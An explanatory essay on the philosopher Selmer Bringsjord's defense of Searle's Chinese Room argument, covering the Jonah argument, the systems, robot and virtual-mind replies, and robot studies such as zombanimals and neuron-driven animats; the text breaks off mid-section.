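# Selmer Bringsjord's defense of John Searle's Chinese Room argument

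## What does the Chinese Room argument claim, and which part does Bringsjord defend?

The Chinese Room argument is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980. Searle concluded that running a computer program cannot by itself produce understanding, however well the program performs. Philosophers and computer scientists have disputed the argument ever since. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has defended Searle's conclusion since the early 1990s. He is an unusual ally for Searle because he builds AI systems and expects machines to take over much of the work people now do.

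### Searle's room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against a view he named strong AI. On this view, a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has a mind, and its program also explains how people understand things. Searle did not object to weak AI, the more modest view that computers can help us study mental abilities by simulating them, whether or not they have minds.

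Searle's example of strong AI was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Any reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants, which Schank called a script. Supporters of strong AI took this to mean that the machine understood the story.

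Searle imagines himself doing what the program does. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks like meaningless squiggles to him because he knows no Chinese. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by shape alone. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions. They call his replies "answers" and the English rules "the program". In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

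Retellings often omit that the people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which Searle answers as an English speaker. From the outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. Since he understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, understanding can't consist in the quality of the answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the core of this, the "narrow argument", to two premises and a conclusion. Lightly reworded, they are:

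1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to any computing system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

A "computing system" here is anything that can run a program, including a person. The argument's logic is simple, so most of the dispute is over the premises. The thought experiment supports premise 2. Many critics accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they object that the program might have produced understanding in something other than him.

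Searle later stated the argument more abstractly. His 1990 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reproduces, has three premises. The first is that programs are formal, or syntactic, because they deal in the shapes of symbols. The second is that minds have contents, or semantics, because their thoughts mean something. The third is that syntax is not enough for semantics. Searle concludes that programs are not enough for minds. The Chinese Room is meant to support the third premise.

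The Chinese Room argument also applies to human minds, because it is meant to refute computationalism, the view that minds are computing systems and that thinking is computation. If understanding Chinese were nothing more than carrying out the right computation, anyone who carried it out would understand Chinese. The man in the room is meant to carry it out without understanding Chinese. Searle was more guarded about a weaker idea, that running a program is some part of what happens when a person understands English. He admitted that he had not shown this to be false, but he thought nobody had given any reason to believe it.

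William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo who has debated Bringsjord for decades, defends a looser computationalism. In *How minds can be computational systems*, Rapaport (1998) argues that the thesis should be that cognition is computable, meaning that some algorithm would turn the same inputs into the same outputs, whether or not human brains work by running one. This version gives up a claim about how brains work, but Searle's argument still applies to it, because Rapaport adds that any device that did run the algorithm would think, which premise 2 denies.

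### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes him, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. Searle answers with a version in which the man memorizes the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. If someone insists that his head now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which. He says that crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding because it passes the test begs the question.

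In the robot reply, Searle's critics concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what its words refer to. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could attach meanings to its symbols by seeing and handling things, as a child does. Searle first points out that this proposal already admits that cognition is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the legs. The man doesn't know this. He still matches shapes by rule, and he has learned no Chinese from being inside the robot.

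### Behavior and experience

Both the argument's claim and the part Bringsjord defends depend on distinguishing what a system does from what it understands. Alan Turing's 1950 test links the two by counting a computer as intelligent if it can pass for a human being in typed conversation. The man in Searle's room passes this test in Chinese. If Searle is right that the man understands none of the conversation, passing the test does not establish understanding.

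Behavior may still be decent evidence of mental states, and Searle comes close to saying so. He thinks it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to a robot whose behavior matched a person's over a wide range, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for the behavior, he thinks we would stop attributing mental states to it. His opponents can object that learning how a thing works is no reason to discard the evidence of what it does. Searle disagrees because he takes the Chinese Room to show that a program can account for such behavior with no understanding anywhere.

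Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, what it is like to see a color, feel a pain or grasp the meaning of a sentence. A philosophical zombie behaves like a conscious being but has no experience. In 1980 Searle wrote mainly about understanding and about intentionality, the property of being about something, which thoughts have. By 2010 he was describing the room as a proof that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this broader claim. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program produces one without the other.

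In 2018 Bringsjord and Rapaport argued over whether meaning can arise from symbol manipulation alone, and Bringsjord appealed to the Chinese Room to deny it. According to the editor Piotr Boltuc's summary in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2018), Bringsjord argued that our understanding is "bound up with subjective understanding". So when he denies that a machine understands, he means the kind of understanding that a subject experiences. A critic who uses the word without requiring experience may disagree with him less than it seems.

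### Bringsjord's two predictions

Bringsjord's case against computationalism dates back to his doctorate. Brown University lists his 1987 dissertation as *The failure of computationalism*, with the philosopher Roderick Chisholm as his advisor. His first main contribution to the debate over Searle appeared in *What Robots Can and Can't Be* (Bringsjord 1992). The fifth chapter, "Searle", presents the Jonah argument, a version of the Chinese Room in which one man runs the whole program in his imagination, and then discusses three objections.

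Bringsjord returned to the subject in his *Review of John Searle's The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1995), which dealt with one of Searle's later books. His second main contribution is a chapter with Ron Noel, *Real Robots and the Missing Thought-Experiment in the Chinese Room Dialectic* (2002), in the essay collection *Views into the Chinese Room*. The chapter brings actual robots into the dispute. Bringsjord and his co-authors also coined the word "zombanimal" for a robot that behaves like an animal without being conscious.

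Bringsjord's underlying position, set out in *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be* (Bringsjord 1994), is that AI will keep producing machines that pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing test, but the "Person Building Project" will "inevitably fail". That is his name for the attempt by AI and cognitive science to build a machine that is a person.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a stronger version of the Turing test, the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must match a person in bodily behavior as well as in conversation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, Bringsjord and the computer scientist Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu write that the machine would have to pass for a human being while, for example, throwing a baseball, eating or teaching a class. They also restate weak and strong AI as goals for engineers. Their weak AI aims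 to build machines that appear to have everything in the human mental repertoire, a much more ambitious goal than the research tool Searle had in mind. Strong AI aims to build artificial persons, including their phenomenal consciousness. They think philosophers would find it exceedingly hard to show that weak AI must fail. Bringsjord expects weak AI to succeed and strong AI to fail.

He has argued for the optimistic prediction as well as the pessimistic one. According to the jacket text and contents list on Ex Libris' page for *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, the 1992 book includes a discussion of computer-generated fiction and a sketch of an algorithm for solving murder mysteries, which he develops from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". In the introduction he says that we are heading toward the world of the film *Blade Runner*, where only a scanner pointed at the pupils can tell androids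 from people. He expects this to make people take seriously the old classroom puzzle of how you know that the person beside you isn't a robot.

The two predictions would contradict each other on some views of the mind. If being a person just meant behaving like one in every situation, a machine that passed every test would be a person, and the Person Building Project would succeed. Bringsjord therefore needs a reason to think that a machine can behave as if it understands without understanding, and the Chinese Room is meant to supply one. If the man can give perfect answers in Chinese without understanding them, so can a machine, and improving its answers would not give it understanding.

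This means that advances in what machines can do don't count against Bringsjord's position. By 2022 large language models could write poems, college-level essays and computer programs, and could pass exams that screen people for the professions. Someone who had denied that computers could ever do such things would have had to revise their view, but Bringsjord had forecast progress of this general kind thirty years earlier. Machine performance can't support his position either, so his pessimistic prediction has to rest entirely on arguments. Nor can it settle his disagreement with Rapaport, who considers the same imagined future and concludes that artifacts that pass the Turing test will inevitably be persons.

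Searle's argument alone does not establish Bringsjord's larger thesis that persons are not automata of any kind. Searle never said that machines cannot think. He held that brains are machines, and that a man-made machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could presumably think too. He thought even some quite different chemistry might work, but regarded that as an empirical question. He denied that anything thinks solely because it runs the right program. Bringsjord defends this negative claim, which counts against building a person by programming alone. To support the larger thesis, he adds arguments from free will, Gödel's theorems and introspection.

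### How AI researchers receive the argument

In their encyclopedia entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu acknowledge in a "report from the trenches" that AI practitioners generally reject the Chinese Room argument, and that believers in strong AI commonly find it silly as well as unsound, a fanciful story far removed from anything engineers do. They call this rejection "thoroughly unsurprising".

They consider Rapaport's response the most formidable from within the field. Rapaport accepts that AI systems are syntactic but argues that the right syntax can constitute semantics. He says some of a system's internal symbols come from perception and stand for things outside it, while others are concepts of those symbols. A rich enough network of these symbols could interpret its own symbols without an outsider to supply their meanings. This directly attacks the step from syntax to semantics in Searle's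 1990 version, and it can't be dismissed as a misunderstanding of the Chinese Room story.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu illustrate the more common attitude with John Pollock, a philosopher who built an AI system called OSCAR. Pollock predicted that once OSCAR was fully functional, we would attribute thoughts and feelings to it by analogy, on the same grounds we use for other people, and that philosophical arguments to the contrary would be "passé". This may well be right about what people will do, but it is weaker as an answer to Searle, because it assumes that behavior can settle whether a machine has thoughts and feelings, which is the point in dispute.

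Bringsjord and Govindarajulu answer Pollock differently. They say that researchers rarely even pursue "deeply semantic" language processing, so Searle could look at any of AI's successes, including IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and still find no understanding. They wrote this around 2018, before language models could do what they do now. If they meant that machines performed poorly, the remark is outdated, and Bringsjord was never entitled to make it, because he thinks good performance proves nothing. The remark is more defensible as a point about method. Engineers were not trying to build meaning in, and a system's success at conversation would not show that it had acquired meaning anyway.

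On the danger of intelligent machines, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu separate behavior from mind more firmly than Searle did. In 2014 Searle dismissed fears of malicious superintelligent machines, arguing that malice requires consciousness, which computers lack. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu find this reply remarkable. A machine can beat you at chess whether or not it is conscious, and they see no reason why war should be different. An autonomous weapon that "decides" to kill without experiencing the decision is just as dangerous as one that does experience it.

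## Does the systems reply survive Bringsjord's Jonah argument?

Part of the systems reply survives. Jonah runs a whole Chinese-speaking program in his imagination, without a rulebook, paper or room, so there is no larger system around him that could understand Chinese instead. But his case does not rule out that running the program creates a second mind in his head that understands Chinese although he doesn't.

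The contents list on Ex Libris for Bringsjord's 1992 book does not identify the three objections to Jonah that he discussed there, or his answers. The best-known objections to a one-man version of the room come from philosophers writing about Searle's memorizing man. Jonah also does all the work in his head, so these objections apply to his case too, however Bringsjord defended it.

### One question in Chinese

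Suppose Jonah knows no Chinese but has learned a program that can pass for a native speaker in writing. A woman hands him a slip of paper that reads 你多高？, which means "How tall are you?" Jonah doesn't know that it is a question. In his imagination he carries out the steps a computer would, matching shapes and storing and replacing strings. He ends up with 一米六五 and copies it onto the slip. The woman reads "one meter sixty-five", an ordinary answer, and writes her next question.

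Jonah himself is one meter eighty. If you ask him in English what he has just told her, he can't say. He doesn't know that he gave a height, let alone that it was the wrong one for him. He can explain exactly how he got from the first string to the second, but not what either of them means. Searle and Bringsjord would say that he therefore doesn't understand them.

*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) also suggests comparing how Searle responds to a joke in written Chinese with how he responds to the same joke in English. Jonah could write the Chinese for "very funny" at the right moment without being amused, and then laugh when somebody told him the joke in English.

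Put into premises, the argument is Searle's narrow argument with Jonah in place of the man in the room and a third premise added. The wording adapts the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's and is not Bringsjord's own:

1. If strong AI is true, some program produces an understanding of Chinese whenever anything runs it.
2. Jonah could run that program in his imagination and still not understand Chinese.
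3. Nothing else would be present that could understand it.
4. Therefore strong AI is false.

Most of the critics attack premise 3, though Larry Hauser's objection is to premise 2.

### What Jonah adds to the memorized rulebook

In its original form, the systems reply says that Searle should consider whether the whole system understands Chinese, not just the man in the room. Georges Rey, for example, said in 1986 that the man is only the system's central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out instructions. Nobody expects that part to understand Chinese by itself. Jonah is the processor, the memory and the program store all at once, so defenders of this version of the reply can't attribute the understanding to a larger system of which he is only a part.

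The Stanford Encyclopedia compares Searle's memorizing man with Otto, from an argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto is losing his memory, so he keeps information in notebooks. If he can regain an ability by moving information out of his head, then Searle should gain any ability the room had by moving its contents into his own head. Jonah has likewise taken in everything the man in the room was supposed to lack, and he still can't say what 你多高 means.

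Searle's man had already got this far, so Jonah's case adds only a little to his. The appeal to imagination mainly makes clear that Jonah is aware of the whole process. Someone who has practiced a set of rules for years may apply them without attention, and a critic could suspect that some understanding had developed without his noticing. There is less reason to suspect this if Jonah pictures every step.

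Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, reports that Stevan Harnad, who has serious disagreements with Searle on other points, calls the memorized version "decisive" and regards talk of a further system inside Searle as ad hoc. A defender of strong AI does have to make an odd claim here. Premise 3 requires that claim to be false, and its oddness doesn't show that it is.

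### From the man to his parts

Jack Copeland argues in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that the conclusion of Searle's original argument doesn't follow. The argument goes from a premise about the man, that manipulating symbols doesn't enable him to understand Chinese, to a conclusion about the system he belongs to. Copeland compares this to concluding that a company has never sold pajamas to Korea because Bill, its cleaner, has never sold any there. He agrees with Searle that simply asserting that the system understands begs the question, but his objection doesn't depend on the system understanding anything.

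The pajama example does not damage the Jonah argument, because Jonah is not one part of a larger system in the way a cleaner is one part of a company. Copeland accepts that the memorized version is valid if Searle adds two premises, that the system is part of the man and that no part of the man can do something the man cannot. Jonah's case makes the first premise about as secure as it could be. The second, which Copeland calls the Part-Of principle, is the weak one.

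In Copeland's counterexample, fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without damaging it or impairing his faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man watches the formulas appear on a screen but doesn't understand them. So a part of him can prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

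In a later version of this story, the stolen brain tissue solves tensor equations. Damper finds this version wildly implausible and sympathizes with Harnad, who calls such inventions "heroics". But implausibility is a poor objection here, because one possible case is enough to refute a general principle. A man who can run a fluent Chinese program in his imagination is also hardly more believable than the kidnapped man.

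A defender of Bringsjord has a better reply. The kidnapped man has no access to the program in his cortex, and its results go straight to the screen, whereas Jonah performs every step deliberately and writes down the results himself. This difference suggests a narrower principle: if someone knowingly carries out every step of a process and doesn't understand Chinese, then the process doesn't produce an understanding of Chinese. Copeland's example is not a counterexample to this principle.

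Nothing in Jonah's story supports the narrower principle either. In 1948 Turing described a chess program he had written for a "paper machine", meaning a person who follows written instructions. The person's opponent can lose even if the person doesn't know how to play chess or that the strings of symbols are chess moves. The two sides disagree about whether understanding Chinese is like playing chess in this way, so Jonah's defenders can't take the principle for granted.

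Damper doubts that Copeland's objection is separate from the systems reply. He argues that if the systems reply is only the claim that the system *could* understand, it already includes Copeland's point. The systems reply survives the Jonah argument in that modest form.

### A second mind in Jonah's head

David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who memorized the program would not become the system but would be more like someone with multiple personalities. One person in his head would speak only English and the other only Chinese, so we could conclude nothing about the Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese.

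This leads to the virtual mind reply, which Marvin Minsky and others suggested as soon as Searle's paper appeared. On this view, a running program may create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the whole physical system. Removing the room and the paper does not affect this reply, because its proponents never identified the new mind with those objects.

Cole complains that discussions of the Chinese Room hardly ever spell out the conversation. Schank's programs had to answer only a few questions, all in the third person. A program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would clearly not be the operator's. Jonah is one meter eighty, but the answer was one meter sixty-five, and his memories and opinions had no influence on it. So if anybody understood the question,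 it was somebody else, whose beliefs came from the program and its data.

Cole also imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers might show different memories and beliefs, and each speaker might deny knowing the other's language. A single mind can't both know Korean and not know it. Cole concludes that there would be two minds, neither identical with the operator.

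These arguments establish whose mind it would be if there were one, but not that there is one. A novelist can write two characters who contradict each other without creating two more minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers video game characters as a familiar model of virtual agents, but Bringsjord could use the same model, since a game character can speak perfect Chinese without anyone supposing that it understands the language.

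Still, defenders of the virtual mind reply don't have to prove that the second mind exists. Jonah is supposed to refute strong AI, but his own ignorance is poor evidence about anybody else. Tim Maudlin made this complaint against Searle in 1989, saying that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or separate minds existing at the same time. Maudlin's main target in the same paper was the computationalist claim that a machine running a program could be conscious, which he attacked with an imaginary computer made of water buckets. One can therefore reject computationalism about consciousness and still think that Searle's answer to the systems reply fails.

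John Haugeland's objection fits Jonah even better than it fits Searle. Haugeland wrote in 2002 that Searle was now asking what it would be like if he consciously implemented, in his own mind, the formal structures that are, according to the theory, enough to implement another mind. This closely describes Jonah. On Haugeland's view, it doesn't matter that the implementer understands no Chinese, because strong AI never included the claim that he would. Rapaport, reviewing the collection in which this appeared, reports that Haugeland accuses the Chinese Room argument of a part-whole fallacy and of equivocation. Jonah may avoid the simplest part-whole mistake, since he does the whole job, but the point about implementers still applies to him.

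Inspecting the steps of a process may be the wrong way to look for understanding, even though Jonah, unlike an ordinary processor, can inspect everything that happens and finds none. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a person could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see neurons releasing chemicals and no understanding of English, although Searle himself says that his brain understands English. Cole imagines instead that each of his own neurons is conscious. Even if they all thought only in Chinese, he says, they could jointly produce somebody who understands English.

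Jonah does make the virtual mind reply harder to defend. Its supporters have to accept that a man could bring a second person into existence by imagining a program in enough detail, and presumably that this person's thoughts would stop whenever the man lost concentration. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds a similar consequence very implausible. He imagines a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and rejects the idea of a disembodied understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the people carrying out the program. These are reasons to doubt that a second mind would appear, but they don't establish premise 3, which claims that one couldn't.

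### Who has to prove what?

In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer (2009) agrees with Searle and Copeland that the usual forms of the systems reply beg the question. But Shaffer finds that Searle also needs to prove, and never does, that if the man lacks a native speaker's mental states, then syntax is not enough for mental content.

Shaffer challenges this step by describing a possible world that differs from ours at most in having a law of nature that makes meaning emerge from sufficiently rich systems of syntax. In that world, the man in the room might lack a native speaker's mental states because his system isn't rich enough, while a richer one would produce them. Searle's story doesn't rule out such a law, and Shaffer adds that this world may be our own.

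Defenders of the Jonah argument could answer that meaning in Shaffer's world depends on the extra law, so syntax by itself still isn't enough. Searle's slogan would then stand but matter much less, because someone trying to build a mind only needs the right program to produce one under the laws that actually hold. If a law like Shaffer's holds in our world, the program will produce a mind, and we can't infer from Jonah's failure to understand Chinese whether such a law holds.

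### Could Jonah understand without knowing it?

The objections so far accept Jonah's denial of understanding, but Hauser questions whether such denials are reliable. According to Rapaport's review, Hauser argued in 2002 that the Chinese Room depends on the "dubious" principle that a person's own denial of understanding has special authority. It seems to Searle that he doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that he doesn't. Copeland likewise objects that Searle treats the man's denial as proof without defending the assumption that the man can't be mistaken.

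Rapaport supports Hauser with an everyday example. Block had said that if you ran such a program, you would be aware only of working out which noises to make next, given the noises you hear and the notes on your mental scratch pad. Rapaport answers that this is a good description of a beginner speaking a second language. The beginner might deny understanding the language while a native speaker says he does, and Rapaport thinks the native speaker's judgment should prevail.

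Bringsjord can answer much of this, because Jonah's lack of understanding shows in his behavior as well as in how things seem to him. A beginner can usually say in his own language roughly what a conversation was about, but Jonah can't. If the next slip says in Chinese that the building is on fire, he will write a suitably alarmed reply but make no attempt to leave, so anyone watching can see that he hasn't understood. Hauser could say that Jonah does understand the warning, but that this understanding is cut off from his English and from his ability to act on it. It would then be hard to say what made the understanding Jonah's rather than someone else's, and the objection would have turned into the virtual mind reply.

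Bringsjord also has a quicker answer, since he ties understanding to subjective experience. If Jonah has no experience of understanding Chinese, he doesn't understand it in Bringsjord's sense. This helps against Hauser but not against Cole or Maudlin, because a second mind's experiences would not be Jonah's.

The example of the fire depends on Jonah staying in his chair, and Damper gives a reason to be less confident that he would. He remembers learning multiplication tables by rote as a child, and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. He admits that a teacher was helping him understand, while Searle's man doesn't even know that he is answering questions. But Damper argues that running a fluent program in one's head is so far beyond human ability that nobody knows what it would be like.

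John Preston, one of the editors of *Views into the Chinese Room*, considers it irrelevant in principle that no human being has the necessary speed or memory. That is a fair defense of imagining the feat, but it doesn't establish what the man would understand once he had performed it. On this point, the Jonah case is weaker than the original room. Most people can easily picture someone looking up shapes in a book and learning nothing from them, but almost nobody can picture holding an entire fluent program in mind. Anyone who feels sure that Jonah would understand nothing therefore probably believed this before considering the case.

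## Do real robots weaken Searle's argument or strengthen it?

Bringsjord and Noel argued in their 2002 chapter that real robots strengthen Searle's argument. Anthony Freeman, who reviewed the collection in Times Higher Education's *Output* (2003), found this a surprising use of robot research. Jonah's program uses only written symbols, and nothing in it connects the Chinese word for "tall" with anybody's height. Some of Searle's critics think this is why the program produces no understanding, and that a robot with cameras and hands could supply what is missing. If they are right, progress in robotics should weaken Searle's argument.

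The robots are evidence against the idea that a body is enough for understanding. They are much weaker evidence against understanding in a robot that could do everything a person can do, which is the kind of robot Searle's better critics have in mind.

### The robot Dennett asks for

Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, agrees with the philosopher Hilary Putnam that a computer with no eyes, hands or mouth isn't talking about hamburgers when it prints the word. Unlike a program that only converses, people can connect words with things in both directions. They can look at a pizza, a taco and a kebab and say that none of them is a hamburger, and they can follow directions in English to walk to the nearest Burger King.

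Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher who became Searle's chief adversary, made a similar complaint in a commentary on Searle's 1980 article. He called such programs "bed-ridden" and thought them too weak to support any conclusion about what machines understand. He wanted to put the program in a robot and apply the systems reply to the whole robot, which would have to pass what Harnad later named the Total Turing Test. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad ranks this test above Turing's own, which he calls the "pen-pal" level, and below a test that also requires the robot's internal workings to match a human's.

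Searle answered the simpler robot reply by saying that a camera only gives the man in the room more symbols. This answer still has defenders. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) repeats that the man inside the robot only manipulates formal symbols by rule.

Schweizer thinks the answer misses Dennett's point, because nobody was testing the man. In the original room, the man handled the same slips of paper as the people outside. In the robot, the inputs include the light that reaches the camera and the outputs include the movements of the limbs, and the man has no contact with either. He passes symbols between internal parts of a machine, and it is no more surprising that he doesn't understand them than that any other part doesn't.

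Both sides have used cars to argue about what sensors add. Damper describes a computer that replaces the mechanical system controlling a car engine. It senses the state of the engine, simulates the old mechanism and adjusts the fuel mixture and timing. The simulation controls a real engine, and no driver or designer has to interpret its outputs. Nasuto and Bishop, in *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, object that if sensors and motors gave a robot's program mental states, any modern car with sensors and a computer would have them too.

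The two claims are compatible. The computer controls the engine, and it presumably doesn't know what fuel is. So connecting a program to the world can be enough for doing a job without being enough for understanding it. Bringsjord and Noel's robots are further examples of this.

### A Turing test for rats, cats and dogs

Two years before the chapter, Bringsjord, Caporale and Noel proposed an animal version of Harnad's test in *Animals, Zombanimals, and the Total Turing Test* (2000). A judge has to tell an animal from a robot imitating one. Each species has its own test, with separate tests for rats, cats and dogs. A robot that passed the rat test would match everything a rat does, which is only a fragment of what people do.

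Very simple machinery can produce behavior that looks animal-like. In *Vehicles* (1984), a book the three authors cite, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined carts with two light sensors wired to two motors. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the cart swerves away from a lamp as if afraid. If the wires cross, it charges at the lamp. The wiring is enough to explain both behaviors, without any appeal to fear or anger.

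In 2000, Bringsjord, Caporale and Noel thought their tests measured AI better than Turing's did, because AI seemed able to reach only the level of an artificial animal, not an artificial person. As a forecast about performance, this has proved poor. Language models now converse so well that people disagree over whether they have passed the Turing test, as Rapaport (2026) reports in *Has AI Succeeded?* No rat could attempt that test, so machines did not have to master animal behavior before human conversation. A language model would still need a body to take the test for rats.

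The forecast also fits poorly with Bringsjord's earlier prediction that machines would pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing test. The two are consistent only if an "artificial person" must be conscious as well as behave like a person, and in that case no machine's behavior could prove the forecast wrong.

### Are the robots unconscious?

According to Rapaport's review, the 2002 chapter presents zombanimals as real robots that display our outward behavior without consciousness. Robots in 2002 could display only a little of that behavior. Still, if they behaved appropriately in a real environment without being conscious, then sensors, motors and appropriate behavior can't be enough for consciousness.

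Kevin Warwick, a robotics researcher who contributed to the same book, disagreed about robots of this kind. He offered "insect-like" robots as evidence that a machine can be conscious without a program producing its consciousness. Rapaport objects that Warwick gives no evidence that these robots are not computational. Bringsjord and Noel have a similar problem, because you can't tell whether a robot is conscious by watching it avoid a wall.

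Most people would agree with Bringsjord and Noel that a cart with two sensors isn't conscious. A computationalist can agree too, by denying that a wall-avoiding robot runs the right program, so calling simple robots unconscious needn't beg the question. But if these robots lack consciousness because their programs are too simple, we can't infer from them whether a robot that passes the full human test would be conscious.

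Bringsjord has a broader reason for calling robots unconscious. He told Melito (2008), in *Engineering Zombies (Part 1)*, that his laboratory was "trying to engineer zombies", and Melito (2008), in *Dumb Humans and Ruthless Machines (Part 3)*, quotes him as saying that "any AI at all is a form of a zombie". This would cover human-level robots, including those in Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues' *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*. But this is the conclusion Dennett disputes, so a defender of Searle can't use it as a premise against him. The evidence from simple robots therefore counts only against someone who thinks any program becomes a mind once it has a body.

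### Surgery on Searle

The chapter's second argument is the "missing" thought experiment named in its title. In Rapaport's summary, Bringsjord and Noel equip Searle-in-the-room with "the entire system", so that he appears to see things with understanding but "clearly" does not. Nasuto and Bishop describe this as surgery on Searle and joke that the mouse in their own version would come out of it better off.

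Searle had already made a similar claim. In his reply to Dennett, and again in a 1994 reply to Harnad, he said he could be the whole robot and still not understand Chinese. Schweizer finds it far from clear that this makes sense, but surgery at least gives us a way to imagine being the robot.

Suppose surgeons disconnect Searle's eyes from his brain and connect them to a computer that controls his arms and voice. You hold up a red scarf. His hand reaches for it and his voice compliments you on the color, but he experiences only darkness. If this is what Bringsjord and Noel have in mind, it is easy to agree that Searle doesn't see the scarf.

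Now suppose the surgeons connect the computer to the rest of his brain, to do what his visual cortex used to do. He forms beliefs about the scarf, remembers it the next day and sincerely says that he saw it. It is no longer clear that he doesn't see. Rapaport's objection to the word "clearly" applies here. Searle may need the same equipment to appear to see with understanding as he would need to really do so.

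Scientists have already tried a modest version of the second operation on rats. *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, by Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, describes an implant that took over from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, during a spatial memory task. The rats failed the task with the implant off and succeeded with it on. We can't tell from this what remembering was like for them, if it was like anything, but it would be strange to say that they clearly did not remember.

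Damper's general complaint about the Chinese Room applies well here. He accuses Searle of "undersupposing", which means leaving out so many details of a thought experiment that each reader fills them in differently. Two readers who agree about minds may still disagree about whether Searle sees, because they imagine different operations on him.

Rapaport's objection is also limited, because he says only that the equipment might be all that seeing requires. Bringsjord can reply that seeing with understanding requires experience, which no equipment guarantees. That reply depends on the general possibility of zombies, and the robots don't strengthen it.

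### Two things called Searle

Schweizer's objection applies even to the first operation, in which Searle experiences only darkness. Schweizer grants that Searle could become the entire robot and would still, as a conscious subject, understand no Chinese. But he argues that Searle's reply confuses this conscious subject with the whole physical system of Searle's brain and body, since "Searle" can mean either.

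Suppose somebody tells the conscious subject in Chinese to raise his right hand and hop on his left foot. He can't follow the instruction because he doesn't understand it. The physical system can, since otherwise it would fail the test. Because the system has an ability that the subject lacks, we can't conclude that it has no understanding just because he has none.

Bringsjord could correctly answer that hopping on command is only behavior, but Schweizer needs the hopping only to show that what is true of the subject may be false of the system, not to prove understanding. Dennett had made a related suggestion in 1980, that when the man memorizes the rules, either two people share one body or the English speaker has been engulfed by another person who understands Chinese.

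The surgery also removes Jonah's main advantage. Jonah deliberately carries out every step, so he is in a good position to report that none of them involves understanding Chinese. After the surgery, the equipment does the work. Searle may know no more about it than you know about your own visual cortex, so his report that he sees nothing is poor evidence about what the equipment does.

Schweizer says that the failure of Searle's counterexample doesn't confirm the opposing view, and he doesn't conclude that a robot would understand. He argues that the Total Turing Test is itself too weak. Following Putnam, he holds that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's history and community. Most English speakers can't reliably tell gold from chalcopyrite, a mineral that resembles it, but they can talk about gold because they belong to a community whose experts can tell the two apart.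 A newly built robot with English already installed has no such history. It has never touched water, so Schweizer doubts that its word "water" refers to anything.

Schweizer admits that a robot might acquire the right history by living among people. His "Truly Total Turing Test" therefore asks whether machines of that type could develop a language and culture comparable to ours, rather than whether one of them could fit into ours. This standard is demanding, but it barely helps Bringsjord, because a community of machines could meet it in principle and Schweizer's objection to the lone robot concerns its history rather than its lack of experience.

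### Robots driven by living neurons

Nasuto and Bishop defend Searle with stranger robots. Nasuto worked with Warwick and others at the University of Reading on an "animat", a small wheeled robot controlled by living brain cells. The team took cortical tissue from fetal rats, broke up its structure and grew the neurons on a plate with a grid of 64 electrodes. The cells formed a dense network of new connections within about a day and were firing spontaneously within a week. Signals from the robot's ultrasonic sensors stimulated the culture, and a computer turned the culture's activity into commands for the wheels, which allowed the robot to avoid obstacles.

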